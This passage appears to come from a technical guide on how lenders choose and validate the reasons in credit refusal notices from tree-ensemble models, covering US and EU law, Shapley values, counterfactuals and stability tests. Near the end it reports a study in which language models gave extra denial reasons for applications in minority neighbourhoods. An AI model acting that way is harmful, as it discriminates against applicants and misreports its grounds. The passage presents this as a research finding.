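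The experiments with paths cover only single trees, while most machine-learning credit models have hundreds. An ensemble would return one path per tree, which should expose a given feature sooner, but each answer would also reveal much more of the vendor's model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that cryptographic proofs might let an owner demonstrate a property of the model without revealing the model itself.

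They also assume that the owner answers truthfully. They suggest giving the model to a trusted third party that answers for the owner, because queries alone cannot catch an owner who takes both decisions and explanations from a different, cleaner model. An auditor who holds past decisions has a partial defence, which is to mix stored applications in with the invented ones. A substitute model will eventually disagree with a decision the lender has already made. This works best if the records come from somewhere the vendor cannot edit, such as the lender's own archive or the notices that applicants hold.

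## Naming the reasons for a refusal

A trace lists every test applied to an applicant's data, but a refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, so the lender has to choose which of the model's inputs to name. The law limits this choice but doesn't fully determine it, and the choice can depend on which people the lender compares the applicant with.

### What American lenders must disclose

Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The same duty generally applies when a lender worsens the terms of an account or declines to raise a credit limit.

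The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes official comments on how to follow it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

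The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. For the refused applicant in the worked model, "age of credit file" would be enough, and the applicant would have to guess that two years was too short. If a model relies on a factor with no obvious connection to credit, such as the age of a car (the CFPB's example), the lender must still name it.

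The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and an officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If an automatic rule refuses someone because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name the bankruptcy.

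The lender also cannot just copy the explanation that comes with a purchased credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to pass on up to four key factors behind that score, or five if inquiries are among them. According to the CFPB, passing on these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision.

For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Take the applicant with 357 points on Bücker and colleagues' scorecard, and suppose the two groups have these averages:

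| Characteristic | Applicant | Just-passing average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit in use | −13 | −6 | 7 | −1 | 12 |
| Months since last delinquency | −8 | +2 | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| Accounts never delinquent | −4 | +2 | 6 | −3 | 1 |

The main reason for refusing an applicant can be a recent delinquency if the lender compares them with people who just passed, but heavy use of credit if it compares them with everyone. Both answers comply with the regulation, so lenders could get different reasons for the same refusal long before they used machine learning.

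Both methods need a point value for each factor, which a tree ensemble does not have, because each leaf value belongs to a combination of tests. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, but does not define the phrase. In *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post, the agency noted that the two methods date from 1982 and acknowledged that how they apply to current AI models may be uncertain.

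### The 2026 rule and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, leaves the section on notices and its official comments unchanged. The rule removes the effects test, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and tightens the conditions for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. Lenders must still send notices to people they reject as ineligible for such programmes.

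According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, the revised regulation took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing and other organisations sued in May to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and the two sides will file briefs until January 2027. The duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins. It may matter a little more now, because the CFPB still treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if a lender uses it as an intentional proxy for a protected characteristic, and the refusal notice is one of the few places where an applicant could spot such a criterion.

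Two CFPB circulars on complex models are no longer in effect. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the 2022 circular said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when none of the listed reasons fits.

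The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the guidance. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on 2 April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. His column appears to be the only report of it. The numbers are also so similar that he may have confused the two, and a lender should find the 2026 circular itself before relying on it.

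The accuracy rule in the official comments still applies after the withdrawal. A lender breaks it by ticking "insufficient income" when the model refused the applicant for high utilisation. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders that complexity is no excuse, and it made federal enforcement of the rule less likely.

### What European law requires

European applicants rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted both provisions in cases about credit scores.

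In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused an applicant because of a SCHUFA score, and the bureau had declined to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bureau therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on such decisions by arguing that the lender made the final decision.

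The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side.

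The new Consumer Credit Directive adds duties for the lender itself, under national laws that were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and request a review by a person. These rights are in addition to the AI Act's right to an explanation.

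None of these laws requires the lender to give an applicant the full path. The CFPB does not even require the lender to say whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, and the Court of Justice regards a step-by-step account as a poor explanation. A printout of an applicant's route through 1,414 trees would probably not be enough on its own to meet the European standard. The lender still needs the path because it shows which factors the model scored, but not every factor on it is a reason for refusal. The refused applicant's path includes a test for late payments, and having none counted in this person's favour.

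### Dividing the gap with Shapley values

The usual way to get reasons for a refusal from a tree ensemble is to compare the refused applicant with an approved one. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo set out this approach in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They subtract the approved applicant's log-odds from the refused applicant's and divide the difference among the features. For a scorecard, each feature's share is the difference between the two applicants' points for that feature.

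Interactions between features make the division harder. In tree 1 of the worked model, a file younger than 3 years adds 0.8 to the log-odds, but only if utilisation is above 50%. Suppose the reference applicant has low utilisation and an old file. If we switch these to the refused applicant's values one at a time, the 0.8 appears at the second switch, whichever feature that is. Nair and colleagues average the two orders, so each feature gets 0.4.

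With more features, the same idea gives the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. For a feature *j*, it is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(x_{S \cup \{j\}}) - F(x_S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *x_S* is a profile with the refused applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The bracket is the change in log-odds when feature *j* also switches to the refused applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *j*. The contributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' log-odds, so a reviewer can quickly check the code by summing them.

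An exact calculation requires the model's output for every mixed profile, or 8 outputs for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Nair and colleagues show that if features interact only in pairs, four evaluations per pair are enough, or 760 for twenty features. Their method uses only the model's outputs, so it works for neural networks as well as trees. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to calculate exact Shapley values without evaluating every combination.

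Lenders can also reduce the work by grouping features. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the Wells Fargo procedure combines related features into factors that match reasons an applicant could understand, so several measures of credit history might become one factor. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

### One refusal, two comparisons

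The refused applicant has 82% utilisation, no late payments, a 2-year-old file and 4 inquiries, and a log-odds of −0.2. Compare this person first with a low-risk approved applicant who has 30% utilisation, no late payments, an 8-year-old file and 1 inquiry. The low-risk applicant's log-odds is −2.9, so the gap is 2.7. Late payments are the same for both and contribute nothing. The other three features can switch in six orders:

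| Order of switching | Utilisation | Inquiries | File age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, inquiries, file age | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Utilisation, file age, inquiries | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Inquiries, utilisation, file age | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Inquiries, file age, utilisation | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| File age, utilisation, inquiries | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| File age, inquiries, utilisation | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
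| **Average** | **1.6** | **0.7** | **0.4** |

Utilisation is the main reason by a wide margin. The notice would list utilisation, inquiries and the age of the file.

The same person can also be compared with an approved applicant near the cutoff, who has 60% utilisation, no late payments, an 8-year-old file and 3 inquiries. This applicant's log-odds is −1.7, or a 15% probability of default, and the gap between the two applicants is 1.5. Three and four inquiries fall on the same side of every test, so inquiries contribute nothing. File age contributes 0.8 and utilisation 0.7, whichever is switched first. The notice would now list the age of the file first and leave out inquiries.

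Both calculations are exact and use the same model, refused applicant and path. The results differ because the near-cutoff applicant is also above the 50% credit utilisation threshold in tree 1, so the refused applicant's utilisation accounts for less of the gap.

Nair and colleagues let the lender choose the reference, and their formula works with any choice. They describe the common practice of setting every feature at or near its best possible value, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. When the reference is an ideal applicant, every weakness looks like a reason for refusal, including those that most approved customers share.

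The official comments do not require lenders to list reasons in order of importance, so swapping the top two may have no legal effect. Leaving inquiries off the notice matters more. The order also matters more if the lender's template has room for only one or two reasons.

The choice of scale can also change the order of the reasons. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because models are usually additive on that scale, but the method also works on probabilities. On the probability scale, the gap of 40 percentage points from the low-risk applicant divides into 21 for utilisation, 11 for inquiries and 8 for file age, which leaves the order unchanged. The order could change in another model, because a given change in log-odds moves the probability more when the estimate is close to 50%.

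### Averages and the tree's own branches

A single reference applicant is easy to explain but may be unusual. A lender can instead calculate Shapley values against many approved applicants and average the results. Averaged over the low-risk and near-cutoff applicants, the values are 1.15 for utilisation, 0.6 for file age and 0.35 for inquiries, which add up to the average gap of 2.1.

Averaging the two applicants' features before the calculation gives a different answer. The average profile has 45% utilisation, an 8-year-old file and 2 inquiries. It falls in the same leaves as the low-risk applicant, so the contributions are again 1.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the near-cutoff applicant has no influence. A tree model's output can change abruptly at a threshold, so an average profile can represent the applicants it averages poorly.

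One variant of TreeSHAP has no reference applicant. When a feature is missing from the set *S*, the calculation sends the applicant down both branches of any test on that feature and weights each branch by the training borrowers who took it. Suppose the training data divided like this:

| Tree | Test | Borrowers who met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilisation at most 50% | 60% |
| 1 | No late payments, among those borrowers | 80% |
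| 1 | File 3 years or older, among the other 40% | 75% |
| 2 | No late payments | 70% |
| 2 | At most 2 inquiries, among those borrowers | 60% |
| 3 | Utilisation at most 70% | 75% |
| 3 | At most 2 inquiries, among the other 25% | 50% |

The algorithm calculates tree 3's output for someone with 4 inquiries and unknown utilisation as 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.025. Across all three trees and all sets of features, the starting value is −1.92, and the refused applicant's score is 1.72 above it. Utilisation contributes 1.13, file age 0.42, inquiries 0.38 and late payments −0.21. File age now ranks slightly ahead of inquiries, but it ranked well behind them in the comparison with the low-risk applicant. Having no late payments counts in the applicant's favour because some of the training borrowers had paid late.

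XGBoost's built-in feature contributions use this variant, which needs no extra data. It has a serious weakness for refusal notices because the starting value reflects all the borrowers in the training data, including those who later defaulted, and is unrelated to the cutoff. In the FICO home-equity data, where 52% of borrowers defaulted, the starting value would be well above any ordinary cutoff. The explanation would then account for the difference between the applicant and an average that the lender would also refuse.

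Some other versions of the Shapley value use correlations between features to estimate the missing ones from the known ones. If a field the model never uses is correlated with one it does use, these versions can assign part of the gap to the unused field. That would be hard to reconcile with the CFPB's requirement that reasons relate only to factors actually scored.

For an American lender, the safest comparison group seems to be approved applicants just below the risk cutoff, because this closely follows one of the CFPB's two methods and helps explain why a refused applicant fell short. The lender should fix the rule for choosing the group before it sees any refusals, so that it can't pick whichever comparison produces the least awkward reason.

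### How often the comparison group changes the reason

Agus Sudjianto, a co-author of the Wells Fargo paper, and Denis Burakov measured the effect of this choice in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit bureau records so that they would know each applicant's true risk. They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records each time, and trained a boosted model that refused the riskiest 20%. In each run, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people whose log-odds were at most 0.3 below the cutoff.

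The researchers chose the 50 in two ways. One was a random sample of everyone in that range. The other took the people who shared the most leaves with the refused applicant, and who were therefore similar in the ways that affect the model's output. The researchers divided the variables into six groups, such as revolving credit and delinquency, and always replaced a whole group at once. This avoids impossible profiles, such as one person's balance with another person's limit and a utilisation that matches neither.

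With the random sample as the comparison group, delinquency was the top reason for 57% of refused applicants and revolving credit for 26%. Switching to the similar applicants changed the top reason for 32% of these applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the lender's choice of comparison group affected the reasons far more than errors in the model did. The 32% would differ in real data, since the researchers deliberately built strong interactions into the risk formula.

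Their most striking example is an applicant with an account at least 90 days overdue, a delinquency one month earlier, and 53% of a $30,809 limit in use:

| | Random sample | Similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation of the reference group | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
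| Contribution of file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random sample, delinquency explains more than the whole gap, because other features count slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group has also fallen behind on payments, so delinquency matters less in that comparison and the difference in utilisation becomes the main factor. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because it showed the largest change of this kind, so it is not typical.

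The notice based on the random sample would name delinquency and file age, while the one based on the similar group would name revolving credit and then delinquency. The similar group has some appeal, because an applicant can pay down a card but cannot undo a missed payment. But a person who missed a payment last month would be surprised to read that the main problem is a half-used credit card. The official comments compare an applicant with just-passing applicants in general, which supports using the random sample.

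The file-age result is also awkward. This applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet file age counts against the applicant by 0.40. The researchers designed the simulation so that older files raise risk for people who use much of their credit. If a real model behaved this way, the lender would have to name file age whenever it was a principal reason, however strange it looked. A validator who sees such a reason should raise it with the developer before the bank sends any notices.

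When features are grouped, a contribution of 1.14 for revolving credit does not show whether the notice should name a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. Here the applicant's limit is close to average and the balance is about twice the average, which points to utilisation. Adding up the separate TreeSHAP values of a group's features does not generally give the group's contribution. It does in the worked model, where features interact only in pairs, but not once three or more features interact across groups.

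Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish the reasons for a refusal from how much a fact reveals about default once the lender knows everything else about the applicant. Heavy card use may add little to what recent missed payments already show, even if the model gives it a large weight. The two say this measure does not supply reasons for a refusal, because a notice has to explain the model's score.

### Comparing leaf by leaf

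Luzio's August 2026 paper treats an applicant's leaf values as coordinates and also uses them to derive reasons for a refusal. For each tree in which the refused and approved applicants reach different leaves, he finds the test where their paths separate. He assigns the whole difference between the two leaf values to the feature in that test, then adds up the differences for each feature.

The worked model shows how this compares with Shapley values:

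| Reference applicant | Method | Utilisation | Inquiries | File age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | Shapley | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Low-risk | Leaf by leaf | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Near the cutoff | Shapley | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Near the cutoff | Leaf by leaf | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

In tree 1, the applicant's path separates from the low-risk applicant's path at the 50% utilisation test, so utilisation is assigned the full difference of 1.5. File age is assigned nothing, even though the leaf value of +1.1 depends on it. The contributions add up to 2.7 under both methods, so the total does not show which method describes the model better.

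The leaf-by-leaf result also depends on the order of the tests within a tree. A developer could rewrite tree 1 to test file age first and utilisation second, and rearrange the leaves so that every possible applicant gets the same value as before. The paths would then separate at file age, which would get 1.5, while utilisation would get 0.7 and inquiries 0.5. The first reason would change even though each applicant's estimate stayed the same. Shapley values against a fixed reference applicant would not change, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

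The advantage of Luzio's table is that a reviewer can trace it back to specific tests. In his example from the FICO data, an XGBoost model with 300 trees gave an applicant a 15.1% chance of a good outcome. The lender's minimum was 50%, and the approved applicant used for comparison scored 73.3%. The refused applicant used 81% of the available revolving credit and the approved one used none. The table assigns 2.260 of the 2.734 gap in log-odds to this difference, spread over 75 trees.

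Luzio also reports that changing utilisation alone has an effect of only 1.110. That raises the score from 15.1% to about 35%, so the model would still refuse the applicant if they paid off the cards. The rest of the 2.260 depends on other features changing too. A contribution shows how a method divides the gap between two people, and it can be a poor forecast of what happens when one of them changes a single thing.

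### The change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have led to approval. It comes from running the model again with different inputs, so it needs no method for dividing credit among features. For the refused applicant, the cutoff is a log-odds of −1.386, and the possible changes give these results:

| Change | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
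|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 45% | Refuse |
| Utilisation between 50% and 70% | −0.9 | 29% | Refuse |
| File of 3 years or more | −1.0 | 27% | Refuse |
| At most 2 inquiries | −1.1 | 25% | Refuse |
| Utilisation of 50% or less | −2.4 | 8% | Approve |
| Utilisation between 50% and 70%, and at most 2 inquiries | −1.4 | 19.8% | Approve |
| Utilisation between 50% and 70%, and a file of 3 years or more | −1.7 | 15% | Approve |
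| File of 3 years or more, and at most 2 inquiries | −1.9 | 13% | Approve |

Reducing utilisation to 50% is the only single change that reverses the refusal. If the applicant owes $4,100 on a $5,000 limit, that means paying off $1,600. File age ranks first in the comparison with the near-cutoff applicant, even though an older file alone would not have led to approval. Of the two reasons in that notice, the applicant can act only on utilisation, because file age increases only with time.

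The Court of Justice's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggests that a table like this could provide much of the explanation that European law requires. American law does not require such a table. The CFPB has said that the notices serve anti-discrimination, educational and accuracy purposes, and a short statement of what would have changed the decision would clearly help with the educational one.

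Nair and colleagues see some difficulties with using the nearest approvable profile as the reference. The model estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so the boundary is uncertain. Each applicant gets a different comparison, which may be hard to explain to several customers at once. Using the nearest profile also assumes that every feature is equally easy to change. They suggest limiting the search to features the applicant can influence.

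Luzio tested how much that restriction matters. His method picks an approved applicant and recommends copying that person's values on the features where the two applicants differ. He compared it with published alternatives by counting how often the model would approve an applicant who followed the advice. He then blocked impossible changes, such as becoming younger or erasing an old delinquency. Before he did so, the advice in the FICO example included raising the average age of the applicant's accounts from 38 to 74 months.

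On the FICO data, the success rate of Luzio's method fell from 97% to 65%. The rate for NICE, a method that looks for the nearest approved applicant and changes few features, fell from 98% to 37%. On a Taiwanese data set of credit card defaults, Luzio's method fell from 100% to 32% and NICE from 100% to 12%. Advice that involves only two or three changes is easy to follow but often fails when one of them is impossible. Luzio reports an average restricted success rate of 57% for his method and writes that nobody should deploy it at that level.

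He also tried choosing the approved applicant arbitrarily instead of by his method, and the unrestricted success rate hardly changed. Copying enough of any approved person's values will usually lead to approval, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a lender has picked the right person for comparison.

A lender that includes such advice in a notice should make clear that the advice describes the decision already made. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns, the threshold may have moved from 50% to 45%, and someone who paid off exactly $1,600 could be refused again.

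## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and stable

The CFPB's January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* describes auto lenders whose credit models used, in some cases, more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had a process for choosing the reasons in their refusal notices but had not checked that those reasons were accurate. Examiners told them to test and validate the process. The lenders updated their policies and sent in validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication. The CFPB refers to institutions in the plural to protect their identity, so there may have been only one lender.

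The CFPB accepted that some lenders use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained, provided the lender can validate the accuracy of those explanations.

The CFPB removed all 35 issues of the series, including this report, from its website on 2 June 2026, according to a letter from four senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Copies remain in the Internet Archive and on former employees' websites, according to American Banker's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the removed material may not reflect the agency's current policy.

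The official comments still require accurate reasons, but an examiner is now less likely to ask how a lender chose them. According to Orrick's *CFPB reportedly set to resume virtual examinations* (2026), the CFPB planned fewer than 70 examinations for 2026, compared with an average of more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. Many lenders' explanations will therefore be tested only by the lenders' own validation teams. Explanations supplied by the party under review can be misleading, so a validation team should compute them from the model file itself wherever it can.

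The examiners asked about what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately represents what the model did for a particular input. Stability is a separate property. A stable explanation stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the random seed used in training.

### Adding up the contributions

The easiest test is to check that the Shapley contributions add up to the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference applicant, as they should. A program can repeat this check for every refusal on file.

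The check catches many faults, such as an explanation program that loads last year's model or leaves out some of the trees. If the program skipped tree 3 of the worked model, the contributions it calculated against the low-risk applicant would add up to 2.0 instead of 2.7.

Contributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the features. An explanation that assigned the entire 2.7 to late payments would have the correct total, although neither applicant has any late payments. A reviewer should therefore also confirm that a feature gets zero if the model never uses it, or if the refused applicant and the reference applicant have the same value for it. This check detects the Shapley variants that give credit to an unused feature because it is correlated with a used one.

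Neither check shows whether the lender picked a suitable reference. Sudjianto and Burakov note that an exact total shows only that the contributions account for the comparison the lender chose.

### Changing the named factors

If a notice names utilisation as the main reason, giving the applicant the reference applicant's utilisation should lower the estimate, and by more than the same change to a feature the notice leaves out. For the refused applicant and the low-risk reference, the results are:

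| Feature reset | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds when reset alone |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Inquiries | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| File age | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The order matches, so the explanation is accurate as a ranking. The amounts differ because some effects depend on two features together. Resetting either utilisation or file age removes the 0.8 that tree 1 adds for a young file with high utilisation, so the last column counts that 0.8 twice. A reviewer who expects each contribution to equal the effect of resetting that feature alone would reject a correct calculation.

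The size of the change matters too, because a tree ensemble's output is flat between thresholds. Lowering this applicant's utilisation from 82% to 75% does not change the output, although utilisation contributes most to the gap, so a test that makes only small changes to the inputs would miss its effect.

The test also needs a benchmark, because in a model with hundreds of features, a favourable change to almost any of them might lower the estimate a little. Changing randomly chosen features gives a minimum standard. Changing features that closely correlate with the named ones gives a harder comparison, since they carry much of the same information. Either way, the altered profiles should be ones real applicants could have.

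### The FinRegLab experiments

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind on commercial products. Seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) applied their tools to the same four credit models, and the study also covered several open-source tools. The models, which the researchers built on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, were a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

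Each tool identified the features behind individual refusals, and the researchers checked the results in two ways. First, other applicants with similar credit characteristics should also be likely to be refused. Second, changing the identified features in a favourable direction should reduce the predicted risk more than changing random or closely correlated features. Some tools passed both checks, but others identified features that did no better than correlated or even random ones.

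The gap between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models than for simple ones. No tool performed best on every task. The tasks also included explaining disparities between groups of applicants and why a model behaved differently on later data.

The more accurate tools largely agreed, though less so on complex models. Much of the disagreement came from how finely the models divided the data. A logistic regression might use one variable for past mortgage delinquency, while a machine-learning model has separate variables for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers accounted for correlations and broader families of features.

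Blattner and colleagues used data on real borrowers, so they had no correct answer against which to check each tool's explanations. They could show that a tool beat the benchmarks, but not that it had identified the most important features. The credit bureau had also masked some feature descriptions, so they could not test how lenders turn a model's features into the reasons given to applicants.

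Eighteen months after this study, CFPB examiners found lenders that had not validated their reasons at all. Research has moved faster than practice, and researchers have since tried to fill gaps such as the lack of a correct answer to compare explanations against.

### Known answers

A reviewer can test an explanation tool on a model small enough to solve by hand. If the tool claims to compute Shapley values against the low-risk reference, it should return the contributions in the table above for the refused applicant, and 0 for late payments. If it returns anything else, it has a fault or is using a different reference. The test takes very little time and works even if the vendor keeps its code secret, but a tool can pass on a model with three trees and still use a poor approximation on one with a thousand.

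Simulated borrowers provide a different kind of known answer, because the researcher writes the formula that determines their risk. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the leading reason for refusal differed between the trained model and the true formula for about 7% of refused applicants, with little variation across the five runs (5.8% to 8.2%).

The model ranked borrowers almost as well as the true formula did, with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869 compared with 0.865 to 0.870. A validator who checked only ranking would find little to improve. The typical error in an individual's log-odds was 0.20 to 0.23 among all test applicants and 0.23 to 0.30 among refused applicants, whose log-odds differed from the comparison group's by 1.48 on average. Reviewers should therefore test explanations on refused applicants rather than on a random sample of all applicants.

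The 7% reflects errors in the model, because both calculations used the same explanation method. It is not an error rate for notices. A notice has to describe the factors that the lender's model scored, so one that does so correctly is accurate even if the model is mistaken.

Simulation can also expose inaccurate methods whose results would look as plausible as those of accurate ones on real data. Sudjianto and Burakov tested several ways of estimating how much a fact reveals about default once the lender knows the rest of the record. Among applicants for whom file age mattered, the scorecard's weight of evidence pointed in the right direction 28% of the time, while a regression on the full model's probabilities did so 99% of the time. For instalment debt, which had very little effect, the best of their methods based on counting similar borrowers had a typical error of 0.18, about twice the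 error from assuming no effect for anyone.

A good result on simulated borrowers may not carry over to a bank's real borrowers. The simulation derives six groups of variables from three hidden factors (financial stress, credit maturity and credit seeking), and it has no reporting errors or missing-value codes. A bank could make the simulation more realistic by basing it on its own data, but it would still have to guess the formula.

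### Retraining the model

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested whether Shapley feature rankings stay the same when a model is retrained. They used 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan and trained 100 XGBoost models with identical settings but different random seeds. The models had 79 features after each category was turned into its own yes-or-no feature. For each model, they ranked the features by the sum of their absolute Shapley values over all accounts. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

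| Feature | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| Payment amount recorded for September | 3rd in 29, 4th in 49, 5th to 7th in 22 |
| Revolving credit in use in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late in April | 79th in all 100 |

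They summarized the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of models, *n* the number of features, and *S* the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. The result was 0.9775, and Lin and Wang conclude that the rankings are consistent, especially at the top and bottom.

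With 79 features, even a *W* as high as 0.9775 allows features to change rank a lot between models. It implies an average rank correlation of about 0.977 between two of the models, so a feature typically moves about five places from one model to the next. Ranks change even near the top, where September's payment amount fell outside the four most important features in 22 of the 100 models.

These rankings describe whole models, so they do not show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change. To find out, a reviewer can keep the refused applicants and the reference group fixed, explain the refusals with each retrained model, and count how many notices would differ. The study also covers only one data set, one type of model and one training period. Retraining on a later year's borrowers would probably change the rankings more.

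Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses an unstable feature in explanations to customers. In the United States, the notice must still name the feature if it was a principal reason the live model refused someone, even if another random seed would have ranked it much lower. The lender should deal with the instability in the model, for example by merging near-duplicate features or averaging over several seeds.

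### Small changes in the inputs

Two almost identical applicants should usually get the same reasons, but a correct explanation can still change abruptly. When the refused applicant has 71% utilisation, file age contributes 0.8 and utilisation contributes 0.7, measured against the near-cutoff applicant, who has 60% utilisation and an 8-year-old file. At 70%, the refused applicant falls on the other side of the threshold in tree 3, and utilisation contributes nothing. The lender refuses in both cases, but gives two reasons in the first notice and one in the second.

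Both explanations are accurate. The model's output jumps at 70% utilisation, so the explanation has to change there too. A reviewer should first check whether the altered input crossed any threshold in the model. If it crossed none and the reference group stayed the same, exact Shapley values cannot change, so any change in the reasons comes from the explanation method, often because it relies on random sampling. If it did cross a threshold, the reasons can change even when the score does not, because the calculation also scores mixtures of the two applicants' values, and these can reach tests that are not on the refused applicant's own path. If the score changes as well, the reviewer should ask the developer whether a one-point difference in utilisation should affect it that much.

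A sharper test is to change an input that should be irrelevant. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) applies this test to language models that assess real US mortgage applications and give reasons for denial. The paper compares two versions of each application that differ only in whether the property is in a mostly White or a mostly minority neighbourhood. Some models gave additional reasons when the neighbourhood was mostly minority, and the actual lender had not cited most of them.

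The models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly in any case. The average Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either, was between 0.21 and 0.40, depending on the model and the group of applicants. A low figure doesn't prove that a model misreported its reasoning, because the model and the lender may have had different grounds for refusing. The added reasons are more troubling, because nothing about the borrower had changed.

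### Disagreement between methods

Besides Shapley values, lenders often use LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant, scores them with the credit model, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, on credit data. Eight of the ten most important features were the same under both methods, but the order was quite different. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

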